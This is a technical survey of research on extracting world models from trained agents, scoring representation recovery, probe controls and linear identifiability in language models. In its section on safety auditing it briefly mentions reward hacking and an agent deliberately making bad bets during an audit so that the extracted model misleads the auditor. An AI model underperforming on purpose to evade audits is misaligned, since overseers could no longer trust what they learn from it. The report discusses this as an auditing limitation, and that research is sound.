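Suppose three cells lie in a row, with state 1 in the middle, state 2 at the left end and state 3 at the right end. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the middle, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, M = (1, 0.9, 0.9). An action with a value of 0.9 could lead to either end, and we can't tell which from the values.

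P-learning still returns an answer in such cases, which someone could mistake for the agent's belief. If it starts from equal probabilities, and each step keeps them nonnegative and summing to one, it ends with 0 for the middle and 0.5 for each end. The even split comes from the initial guess and doesn't show that the agent considers the two ends equally likely. This is the simplest case of the value equivalence described in the previous section.

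A second goal at the left end adds the row (0.9, 1, 0.81). The three columns are now (1, 0.9), (0.9, 1) and (0.9, 0.81), so no two are the same. If transitions are deterministic, an action's two values must match one of these columns, so they identify the next state. An action with values 0.9 and 0.81 leads to the right end. In this example, recovery is exact as long as the errors in the two values add up to less than about 0.034.

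The second goal alone would have been enough, because its three entries already differ. Letcher and colleagues proved that in a finite deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. The maze and the three-cell row are exceptions because they have cells equally far from the goal.

Random transitions are harder to recover. Under the second goal alone, an action with value 0.9 could always lead to the middle, or it could lead to the left end 47% of the time and the right end 53%. In general, recovery is guaranteed if M has full rank, which requires at least as many goals as states. Having one goal for each state, with a reward for reaching it, meets this condition for almost all policies.

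Fewer goals are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes. With at most N possible next states, N − 1 generic goals are enough if the researcher knows which states are possible, and 2N − 1 are enough otherwise. The three-cell row needs only two goals even with random transitions, because the requirement that the probabilities sum to one provides a third constraint.

Varying the policy or discount factor can't generally replace varying the goal. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues constructed environments whose transitions can't be uniquely determined from the values of a single goal, even if those values are known for every policy and discount factor.

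### From four rooms to a moving arm

Letcher and colleagues almost perfectly recovered the transitions of FourRooms, a small grid world, from agents trained on 1 goal when movement was deterministic, 4 when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 when moves could teleport it.

Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, has continuous states. The theorems for continuous states require goals that cover the whole state space, but the agent trained on only four goals, all of them fingertip positions. Its values were inaccurate, with a normalized error of 0.57, yet the extracted model's error was 0.00012. One possible reason is that P-learning compares values with one another, so errors that are consistent with each other may have little effect on the extracted model.

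The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. They were close to optimal on three kinds of unseen goals: a fingertip position twice as far out as the training goals, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities. No training reward had depended directly on velocity, but an arm's velocity determines where its fingertip goes next. Letcher and colleagues informally hypothesize that training on a few goals tends to produce an accurate model of all the variables those goals depend on. The hypothesis wouldn't cover the brightness of a lamp above the arm, which doesn't affect the fingertip and therefore doesn't affect accurate values.

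Agents that performed better also contained more accurate models. Across networks of different widths and depths, the rank correlation between an agent's return and its model's error was −0.98. Network size could have improved both, so this doesn't show that better models caused the better performance. Four goals don't guarantee a unique solution in Reacher, so the models might have been accurate because the network used to extract them was biased toward smooth motion. The correlation is some evidence against this, because if the bias had supplied most of the accuracy, weak agents should have yielded accurate models too.

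In MountainCar, an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. One agent trained on four position goals and another on four velocity goals. The two extracted models differed from each other by 0.00017, but from the true dynamics by about 0.007, roughly 42 times as much. Letcher and colleagues take this as evidence that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. It also shows that independent runs can share an error. The error might come from the agents' training or from the extraction method, and we can't tell which by comparing the two models.

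### Randomized policies

The proof by Richens and colleagues doesn't cover policies that hedge by choosing actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to such policies for failure rates below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin on every either-or goal always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so at a failure rate of one half, an agent's choices need not reveal anything about its environment. Allowing randomness also loosens the bound, from 0.07 to about 0.12 in the grasping example.

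Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. If an optimal agent would rather bet on two successful grasps in a row than on three failures, then p² is at least (1 − p)³, so p is at least 0.43. If it would also rather bet on two failures than on three successes, p is at most 0.57. Longer runs narrow the range further, and the number of goals needed for each transition grows only in proportion to the depth.

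In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaced the worst-case failure rate with an average over many bets. The argument depends on how much a wrong bet lowers the agent's chance of success. When the odds are 51 to 49, an agent that always takes the wrong side still has 96% of the best possible chance. When they are 75 to 25, an agent with a 4% shortfall can take the wrong side only 6% of the time. An agent with a low average shortfall must therefore get most of the clear bets right, and these are enough to locate p approximately.

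### Hidden states

Real agents rarely observe the full state. When they don't, the conclusion depends on how the goals describe success. Cifuentes found that the theorem still holds if the goals refer to the true states, even when all states look identical to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually complete all 50 grasps without knowing where it is. Only its opening bet matters, and a good bet depends on p. An agent that can't see anything could learn p from feedback about whether it had succeeded.

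This case shows that the goals test whether the agent knows the probability of one transition, but barely test whether it can find its way around. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

The result no longer holds if the goals refer to observations and all states look alike. The agent's actions then don't affect what it observes, so the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. An agent can be optimal without knowing them, and no method could recover them from its behavior.

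Between these extremes, behavior may reveal at most the agent's predictions about observations. Nayebi explains that different hidden dynamics can produce identical observable behavior on every goal up to a given depth, so good performance need not identify the hidden transitions. Good performance does constrain the agent's memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance of following one and a 25% chance of following the other. An agent whose memory treats the histories as identical must bet the same way after both, so its success rate is on average a third below the best possible. This agrees with Allchin's automata, where agents that had failed to learn the state usually earned poor rewards.

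A bet for or against an event shows only whether the agent acts as if the event is more likely than not. Nayebi estimates the probability itself by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning run from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, an optimal agent facing an event with a 72% chance prefers the event to seven of them, which gives an estimate of 0.7. For imperfect agents, the average squared error is at most twice the average shortfall plus 1/(4K²), where K is the number of lotteries. With ten lotteries and an average shortfall of 1%, the typical error is at most 0.15.

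Researchers also need to put the agent in the same situation repeatedly. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, use resets to recreate the agent's history before each query. They prove that an agent optimal on a rich enough set of goals encodes a predictive model of its observations, and that recreating the history only approximately adds only a small error.

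Even exact transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In one of Nayebi's examples, a fair coin decides whether the next state is 0 or 1 in each of two worlds. In the first world, the agent's action makes no difference. In the second, action 1 reverses the coin's result. Both actions lead to each state half the time in both worlds, so the transition probabilities are the same. But if the agent took action 0 and reached state 1, action 1 would also have led to state 1 in the first world, and to state 0 in the second. Someone investigating an accident would want to know whether a different action would have prevented it.

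### Information without a readable model

These theorems show that an agent's behavior or values carry information about its environment, but not that its activations contain a model someone could find and read.

A lookup table could pass the grasping test with one entry for each k from 0 to 50, "right" for the first 25 and "left" for the other 26. Anyone can calculate that p is 0.5 from where the answers change, but no entry contains that number. A real network couldn't store a separate answer for every possible goal, and computing the answers from a shared model may well be easier to learn. But this argument relies on assumptions about how networks learn, which the theorem was designed to avoid.

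The researcher also supplies the list of states to the extraction methods. In Reacher, P-learning received the joint angles and velocities as the variables to predict. If the researcher had described the same arm by the sum and difference of its joint angles, the method could have returned an equally good model in those terms, so its success is no evidence that the network has separate coordinates for the two joints.

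One of Nayebi's corollaries does concern internal representations. If two agents perform almost perfectly on the same bets, and their memories store only the distinctions needed for clear bets, then each memory is an invertible function of the other. This is the weakest kind of agreement discussed in this report, because one memory could still mix factors that the other represents separately.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it. They see advantages over probing activations, because their method needs no access to the network's internals and leaves less doubt about whether the knowledge belongs to the agent or to a probe fitted to labeled states. But the method can underestimate what an agent knows about its environment if the agent plans badly, whereas a probe might still find the knowledge, as in Allchin's planning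 gaps.

The theorem also concerns the true dynamics, not the agent's beliefs about them. To recover mistaken beliefs, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent already has a model and acts nearly optimally according to it. The same procedure then recovers that model, but this result doesn't show that the agent must have one, because it assumes so from the start.

### Use in safety work

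Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the environment, for example to check a plan before an agent carries it out. Richens and colleagues worry that agents will become capable in environments that people can't model themselves. They regard their theorem as a possible solution because it guarantees that researchers can extract a model from any sufficiently capable agent. The guarantee also becomes stronger as agents get better at long tasks, where Richens and colleagues expect problems such as reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) to become important. Letcher and colleagues similarly hope for auditing tools based on extracted models.

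The guarantee is only as reliable as the evidence that the agent is competent at the queried goals. An auditor could check competence by having the arm carry out the grasping goal, but after watching 50 grasps, the auditor could estimate p by counting the successes. When p is 0.5, that estimate has a standard error of 0.07, about the same as the theorem's bound, and it doesn't require the agent's choices. Extraction is therefore most useful when the auditor has other evidence of competence, such as good performance on related goals. The guarantee would not cover an agent that deliberately made bad bets during an audit.

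Real agents are also better at some tasks than others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) rejects the assumption that an agent is equally competent at all goals. It replaces the universal guarantee with a separate one for each transition, based on the agent's performance on goals that isolate that transition. It also emphasizes high success over short horizons, rather than letting very long horizons compensate for frequent failure. The per-transition guarantee suits an auditor who needs to know about one dangerous action more than about the whole environment.

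The number of queries is another obstacle. Testing every combination of state, action and outcome in the 20-state environment, with 50 attempts per goal and every value of k, would take 102,000 queries. Richens and colleagues call for more scalable algorithms. P-learning avoids these queries, but it requires an agent that learns action values. Its theory also doesn't cover hidden states, and Letcher and colleagues haven't tested it on very large finite environments.

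Rare and irreversible events are a more serious gap, because they include many of the accidents an auditor wants to predict. The assumption that every state can be reached from every other excludes permanent damage, such as a smashed cup. Rare events are allowed, but the agent doesn't have to know much about them. If the arm drops the cup once in a thousand lifts, the chance of no drops in 50 lifts is 95%. An optimal agent would bet on no drops, and the extracted model would give the accident zero probability.

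## How is recovery measured when the true features are known?

In a simulator, researchers know the value of every true factor, so they can compare a representation with the factors directly. They usually summarize the comparison as a single score with a maximum of 1. But each score ignores some differences between the representation and the factors. Depending on the score, a perfect result can mean that every coordinate tracks one factor, or only that a probe can decode the factors from all the coordinates together.

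### Three common scores

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with its own learned coordinate. If the factors are z₁, …, z_d and the learned coordinates are y₁, y₂ and so on, then

MCC = (1/d) max Σ |corr(zᵢ, y_π(i))|,

where π assigns a different coordinate to each factor and the maximum is over all such assignments. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, and the absolute value removes the sign. A variant uses rank correlation, so it also ignores any one-variable function that always rises or always falls.

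R² is the share of a factor's variance that a probe explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)².

Here ẑ is the probe's prediction, z̄ is the factor's average, and the sums run over held-out examples. R² is 0 if the probe always predicts the average, and negative if its predictions are worse than that. Researchers usually average R² over the factors.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It starts from a table of importances Rᵢⱼ, which record how much coordinate i contributes to a probe's prediction of factor j. For a linear probe, these can be the absolute values of the weights. Dividing each row by its total gives the shares Pᵢⱼ, and the disentanglement of coordinate i is

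Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_d Pᵢⱼ.

A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if it helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Disentanglement, D, is the average of these scores, weighted by each coordinate's importance. Completeness, C, applies the same calculation to each factor, and is 1 if each factor can be predicted from a single coordinate. Informativeness, I, is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

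The 45° rotation from earlier shows how much the scores can differ. The correlation between z₁ and (z₁ + z₂)/√2 is 1/√2, and the other three pairs have the same absolute correlation, so MCC is about 0.71. A linear probe undoes the rotation exactly, so R² is 1.

| Score | Differences it ignores | Score after a 45° rotation |
|---|---|---|
| MCC, ordinary correlation | Order, sign and scale | 0.71 |
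| MCC, rank correlation | Order, and any rising or falling function of each factor | 0.69 |
| Linear R² | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| Nonlinear R² | Any invertible function that the probe can undo | 1 |
| DCI, linear probe | Order, sign and scale | D = 0, C = 0, I = 1 |

*DCI-ES* adds a score called explicitness, E, which is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as the most complex one. If the simplest probe is linear, I = E = 1 means linear identifiability, whatever D and C are.

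A representation can also score well on a factor it doesn't contain if that factor is correlated with one it does contain. Suppose the arm's angle and the lamp's brightness have a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder outputs only the angle. The best prediction of the brightness is 0.9z₁, which leaves an error variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so R² for the brightness is 0.81. If the researcher tests the same probe on scenes where the two factors vary independently, the error variance is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 and R² falls to −0.81.

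### When the scores mislead

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) studied such errors systematically. They found 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. They mainly argue that each score depends on two separate sets of assumptions, one about the data and one about the encoder. The first covers whether the factors are independent, correlated, or linked by an exact formula. The second covers what kind of mixing the encoder leaves, how many coordinates it has, and whether it spreads a factor over several of them.

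The encoders used to test the scores were built by hand instead of trained. Exactly what each encoder did to the factors was therefore known, so any misleading result came from the score.

Correlated factors inflate MCC. Suppose each learned coordinate is one factor plus half of the other. With independent factors, MCC is 1/√1.25 = 0.89. With a correlation of 0.9, it rises to 1.45/√2.15 = 0.99, although the encoder hasn't changed. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for mixed encoders. D, by contrast, drops to almost zero under moderate linear mixing, where it can't distinguish a linearly identifiable representation from one that recovered nothing.

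Some recovery scores can stay high when the encoder drops factors. MCC was 1 when the encoder kept only one of ten independent factors, because the score covers only factors that have a matching coordinate. Joshi and colleagues prove that D and C also approach 1 in this case as the amount of data grows, because a factor that no coordinate predicts gets no weight in their averages. But R² falls to about the fraction of factors that remain.

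But an encoder can also leave out a factor without losing information. In an electrical circuit, for example, voltage equals current times resistance, so a representation of current and resistance already determines the voltage. R² and D correctly accounted for a redundant factor when it depended on just one other factor, but not when it depended on two, as voltage does. MCC was uninformative in both cases because it stayed at 1 whatever the encoder left out.

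Extra coordinates can make MCC too low and D too high. When the constructed encoder had twice as many coordinates as factors and represented each factor by its sine and cosine, MCC was about 0.85, even though each pair of coordinates determined its factor. With ten coordinates per factor, MCC fell to about 0.65. For linear mixtures, D rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per factor increased from 1.5 to 10, even though the factors were just as mixed. This is a particular concern for sparse autoencoders, which have many more coordinates than the networks they describe.

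Finally, an encoder that outputs random numbers can get a high MCC if there are few examples, because the score is calculated from the best match between coordinates and features. With m coordinates and n examples, the best chance correlation is about √(2 ln m / n). The simulations gave even higher values, with an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many coordinates as examples. Held-out R² stayed near zero.

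Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once m/n, the ratio of coordinates to examples, exceeds about 0.1. This rule is cruder than their formula, which uses the logarithm of m. With 4,096 coordinates and 500 examples, m/n is above 8, but the formula gives only about 0.18. It is safer to follow their other advice and compute the score of a random encoder with the same numbers of coordinates, factors and examples.

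No score that Joshi and colleagues tested met all their requirements. They recommend R² when the factors are correlated, but it can't show whether the factors have separate coordinates. When the representation has extra coordinates, they recommend using several scores together. They also released an evaluation suite so other researchers can repeat these tests. The suite doesn't cover discrete factors or encoders with random outputs, and they leave open how often trained encoders cause the same errors.

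### Controls for probes

R² and DCI both depend on a probe, so they are only as trustworthy as the probe's training and testing. The simplest control is to compare the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. If the lamp is on in 95% of scenes, a probe with 95% accuracy does no better than always guessing "on". Allchin's probe gap subtracted this baseline for this reason.

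Even a probe that beats this baseline may have memorized the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that predict part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

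A linear probe on the language model ELMo was 97.2% accurate on real labels and 71.2% accurate on random ones, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3% accurate on real labels and 92.8% accurate on random ones. Its extra 0.1 points on real labels are therefore not evidence that ELMo contains more information than the linear probe found. With 10 hidden units, the probe was still 97.2% accurate on real labels, but its accuracy on random ones fell to 80.6%.

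*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The control therefore measures memorization on a problem that doesn't resemble language.

When the data are recordings of an agent, researchers also need to keep each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set, because neighboring frames are nearly identical. If they assign frames at random, most test frames have a near copy in the training set. The problem is worse for a quantity that stays fixed throughout an episode, such as an object's mass, because a probe can learn to predict it from any details that identify the episode.

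A researcher should also run the same probe on an untrained network and on the raw observations. If the probe does equally well there, training didn't make the variable easier to read. It also helps to check whether the observations contain the variable at all. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulator where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A supervised network recovered stiffness from the sensor data with an R² of 0.78. A linear probe scored −0.01 on a world model that received the touch signal as an input but didn't have to predict it, and 0.50 when the model also had to predict touch. The first probe score was therefore low because of the model's training objective, not because the information was missing.

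### Testing whether a direction matters

To test whether a network uses the information a probe detects, a researcher can shift the network's activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes as expected. A large enough shift in almost any direction will disturb a network, so *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares each edit with random edits of the same size. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a control direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels, applied at the same layer and strength. Strength also mattered when Bush and colleagues edited the plans of their Sokoban agent. Weak edits had little effect, while very strong ones pushed the activations outside their normal range and worked less well.

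A failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the variable, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why this happens to ordinary linear probes. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance with the target, σ² is the variance along that direction, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and another direction has variance 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely in the accidental direction. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.1.

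Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B. They copied the value along a probe's direction from one person's name to another's and checked whether the predicted birth decade changed to match. With the unpenalized probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. With a penalized probe it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a method that searches directly for the most effective direction. The unpenalized probe had fitted the birth years much better, with an error of 0.07 instead of 0.25, but its direction was useless for changing the output. The probes were fitted and tested on the same data, which favors the unpenalized probe's fit, so these fit errors are weak evidence of accuracy on new names. Even a successful edit can be compatible with several explanations of the network, as a later section discusses.

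Tan and colleagues found that how well a probe decodes a feature can be a poor guide to how the model uses it. In one of their models, a linear probe recovered an object's drag only weakly, but the model's forecasts of gliding objects depended on drag almost exactly as they would in the true physics. In another, a probe recovered drag almost perfectly, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther.

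### Do trained agents have faithful world models?

A world model can contain the current state and still predict the next one badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, therefore call a world model faithful only if it meets two conditions. Write h(z) for the representation of state z, T for the true transition, and T̂ for the learned one. Then

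T̂(h(z), a) = h(T(z, a)) for every state z and action a,

and h must give different states different representations. In other words, predicting the next representation must give the same result as letting the world move and encoding what happens, and the representation must not lose any part of the state. This doesn't require separate coordinates for the factors. If h is any invertible mixture, T̂ can undo it, apply the true transition and mix the result again.

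Latent rollout consistency (LRC) tests the prediction condition. The model encodes the start of an episode, then predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions without seeing further observations. LRC is the R² between the predicted representation and the encoder's representation of what actually happened. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average.

A representation that discards most of the state can be easy to predict, so LRC needs a companion test. An, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, where their test compares predictions from clean and altered images. A constant representation would pass that test, so they also check that the representations of different states stay apart. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use probes for this purpose.

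To show why they measure LRC, probes and reward together, the researchers simulated three faults in CartPole, a task in which a moving cart must swing up a pole and balance it. The planner used the true simulator rather than a learned model, and the researchers added noise to different parts of the system.

With noise in the planner's dynamics and the true state as the representation, probes stayed perfect while LRC and reward fell. When the state was also mixed through an invertible nonlinear function, a linear probe did poorly even without noise and a nonlinear probe stayed perfect throughout, so neither tracked the noise in the dynamics. With exact dynamics and a noisy encoder, LRC collapsed, but probe scores stayed high and reward could too, so low LRC doesn't always mean poor control. Reward can probably stay high because the planner observes the cart again after each action, which leaves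 little time for errors that would ruin a long prediction to grow.

They then tested three kinds of trained world model. DreamerV3 learns from reward and from reconstructing its observations, TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstruction, and LeWM learns to predict its own representations without any reward. They trained each model four times on CartPole, on Pendulum (swinging up a fixed pole) and on Reacher (moving a two-joint arm to a target), both from the true state and from images.

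Probes read positions from most of the models with only 0% to 7% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. For velocities, the figure was 3% to 22%, and models trained on images did clearly worse than those trained on states. The results for CartPole show how much this coincided with poor prediction:

| World model | LRC at 10 steps, from states | LRC at 10 steps, from images | Velocity error, from states | Velocity error, from images |
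|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95% | 64% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 30% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100% | 97% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

Higher LRC didn't always come with higher reward. The controllers of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve tasks despite very low LRC. LeWM had the best LRC from images but failed at CartPole, with a reward of 151, compared with 757 from states. Planning ten steps ahead covers only a fraction of a second, and swinging up the pole requires planning much further.

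Supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's LRC from 30% to 81% but hardly changed its reward. The same change lowered DreamerV3's LRC to 38%, possibly because of how the velocities entered that model. Missing velocities therefore explain only part of the problem. In another test, LeWM received the true CartPole state after it had passed through invertible mixing layers. LeWM solved the task with one mixing layer but not with two, although the state contained the same information in both cases.

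Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models they studied solves its task by faithfully modeling the environment. That seems too strong for models trained on states, since LeWM had an LRC of 99.9% even after 30 steps of CartPole and controlled it well. The test may also be harder for the two reward-trained models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. It used episodes of random actions, which were part of LeWM's training data, but the reward-trained models had learned from their own behavior, so some of their errors may come from unfamiliar states.

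### Good probe results and poor predictions

In an earlier study, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about two other world models, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS predicts game frames as sequences of symbols, and DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise. In the game Pong, linear probes predicted the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND. In Breakout, the R² for the ball's horizontal position was 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND with linear probes, and 0.91 for both with nonlinear probes. Zhang concludes that the models represent the state of the game almost linearly.

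The controls limit what this result shows. Probes recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but so did a probe on the raw pixels. The ball's position is better evidence because the raw-pixel probe failed to recover it. Even so, most of that recovery came from the part of IRIS that compresses single images, which gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The part that predicts the next frame raised it only to 0.85.

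Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probe directions, and the change in its predictions grew steadily with the size of the shift. Zhang interprets this as evidence that IRIS uses these directions. But the paper doesn't report random shifts of the same size, which might have produced a similar pattern, and it measures how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved to the intended place.

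The two studies are compatible because they mostly measured different things. Zhang probed positions in single frames, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also found positions easy to decode. The difficulties they found were in velocities and multi-step predictions, which Zhang didn't test. The simulated fault with noisy dynamics shows that a model can have perfect probe scores and still predict badly.

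The studies also report their results on different scales. If the errors have similar distributions, a velocity error that is 22% of the control's error corresponds to an R² of about 1 − 0.22² = 0.95. That is higher than the R² that counted as a success for the ball in Breakout. A probe score that looks excellent for a single moment can therefore be too low for prediction, because an error in velocity makes the error in position grow over time.

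Results for LeWM differ for a similar reason. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduced LeWM, reports that on a block-pushing task, probes recover physical quantities from it competitively with other world models. *LeHami* (2026) finds that probes predict velocity from LeWM less accurately than guessing the average would. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cut LeWM's input from three frames to one, its velocity error rose from 10% to 130% of the control's.

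How well velocity can be read from a model also depends on what the model has to predict. Tan and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on images, some to predict only the next step and others to predict 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Adding the longer horizons raised R² from 0.30 to 0.64 for velocity and from 0.85 to 0.99 for position.

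## Do separately trained language models arrive at the same features?

The true factors are unknown for language models, so the practical test is whether separately trained models learn the same features. If two models make identical predictions, their final representations provably differ only by a linear map. Real models' predictions never match exactly, and the guarantee is much weaker when they only nearly match.

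### Equal predictions and the last layer

A language model reads a text x and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its last layer represents the text as a vector f(x) with d coordinates. The model also stores a vector u_y for each token y, and its probabilities are

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·u_y) / Σ exp(f(x)·u_k),

where the sum runs over all tokens k. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models of this form.

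Suppose a second model, with f′ and u′, gives the same probabilities for every text. Pick any token as a reference and call its vector u₀. Dividing the probability of token y by that of the reference token cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

f(x)·(u_y − u₀) = f′(x)·(u′_y − u′₀).

Both sides are the log odds of token y against the reference. Now repeat this for d different tokens, and let the differences u_y − u₀ be the columns of a matrix L, with L′ for the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

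f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x).

The matrix on the right doesn't depend on the text, so a single linear map converts one model's representation into the other's.

For example, let d = 2 and let "the" be the reference token. In the first model, the differences for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the two coordinates are the log odds of "cat" and of "dog" against "the". In the second model, the differences are (1, 1) and (0, 1). A text at (2, 1) in the first model must be at (1, 1) in the second, because both positions give log odds of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The second model's first coordinate is the log odds of "cat" against "dog", so the two first coordinates mean different things even though the models contain the same information.

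Without further assumptions, the result can't be stronger, because multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix A and every u_y by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It takes at least d + 1 tokens, and the smallest version of GPT-2 has more than enough, with 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. A classifier with ten classes has only nine independent differences, so the condition fails if its last layer has more than nine dimensions. It also fails if the token vectors all lie in a smaller subspace. Roeder and colleagues argue that this almost never happens exactly in networks that start from random weights. But coming close to failure is also a problem, because small disagreements in the log odds can then produce large changes in the coordinates. If the difference for "dog" were (0, 0.01), a disagreement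 of 0.01 in the log odds would move the second coordinate by 1.

They tested the theory on four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. They measured similarity by canonical correlation, which finds the linear combinations of two representations that correlate best and averages their correlations. It is 1 if a linear map relates the two representations. Between models, the last layers were much more correlated than three earlier layers, as the theorem would suggest, though it doesn't strictly cover this comparison because the four models have different widths and make different predictions. In smaller experiments on images, the similarity between runs increased with more training data and larger networks.

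### Which properties the models share

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes both the diversity condition and the requirement that the models have equal width. Without them, two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts of their representations that affect predictions differ by an invertible linear map. Suppose f(x) has three coordinates, but the third coordinate of every token difference is zero. The third coordinate of f(x) then has no effect on the predictions and can be any function of the text. A second model could have a different function there, or only two coordinates, and still make the same predictions. A probe on the last layer might therefore decode something from the third coordinate that can't affect the next token.

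Some linear properties must hold in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. Suppose one model reads a text s followed by the question "Is the text written in English?", and the log odds of "yes" against "no" equal w·f(s) + b, where f(s) is the model's representation of the text without the question. A second model with the same predictions gives the same log odds. If its representation f′(s) is related to the first by a matrix M, so that f(s) = Mf′(s), then the log odds equal (Mᵀw)·f′(s) + b, which is linear in f′(s). A linear probe that works on the first model therefore has an equivalent on the second, as long as w lies in the part of the representation that affects predictions.

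Angles and distances don't carry over from one model to another. In the "cat" and "dog" example, texts at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles in the first model. In the second model, the same texts are at (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which are 135° apart, so features that look unrelated in one model can look opposed in another.

If two differences between word vectors are parallel in one model, they must also be parallel in any model with the same predictions, but only within the part of the space that affects predictions. For example, researchers have often found that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that affects predictions, this is equivalent to the log odds of "easy" against "easiest" being a fixed multiple of those of "lucky" against "luckiest" across all texts.

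Yet published plots of whole representations often show parallel directions too. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the choice of dimension, the architecture or the training method may favor some of the equivalent models over others. Their theorem explains why models would share a linear property, but not why the property would appear at all.

### When predictions are only close

Exact equality is unrealistic. For instance, even a perfect training run couldn't match the data exactly, because the formula for p(y|x) gives every token a nonzero probability, while some sequences never occur in real text.

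Researchers usually measure how much two models' predictions differ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log p(y|x) − log p′(y|x) over texts x and tokens y drawn from the first model. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates the two models' representations.

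Their construction can be illustrated with image classes arranged around a circle. Each class has an output vector pointing in a different direction, and its images cluster around that direction. A second model puts the classes in a different order and moves each cluster along with its class. Both models give the correct class the highest probability, but they differ in which classes come next. Lengthening the output vectors shrinks the probabilities of the incorrect classes towards zero in both models, without moving the clusters. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

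The linear map in the earlier proof comes from log odds, which can differ greatly between two models when both tokens are very unlikely, even if the models' output distributions are close. Suppose that for a picture of a truck, one model gives "automobile" a probability of 10⁻⁴ and "ship" 10⁻⁸, and the other model swaps these probabilities. This adds only about 0.0009 to the KL divergence between the models, but the log odds of "automobile" against "ship" are 9.2 in one model and −9.2 in the other.

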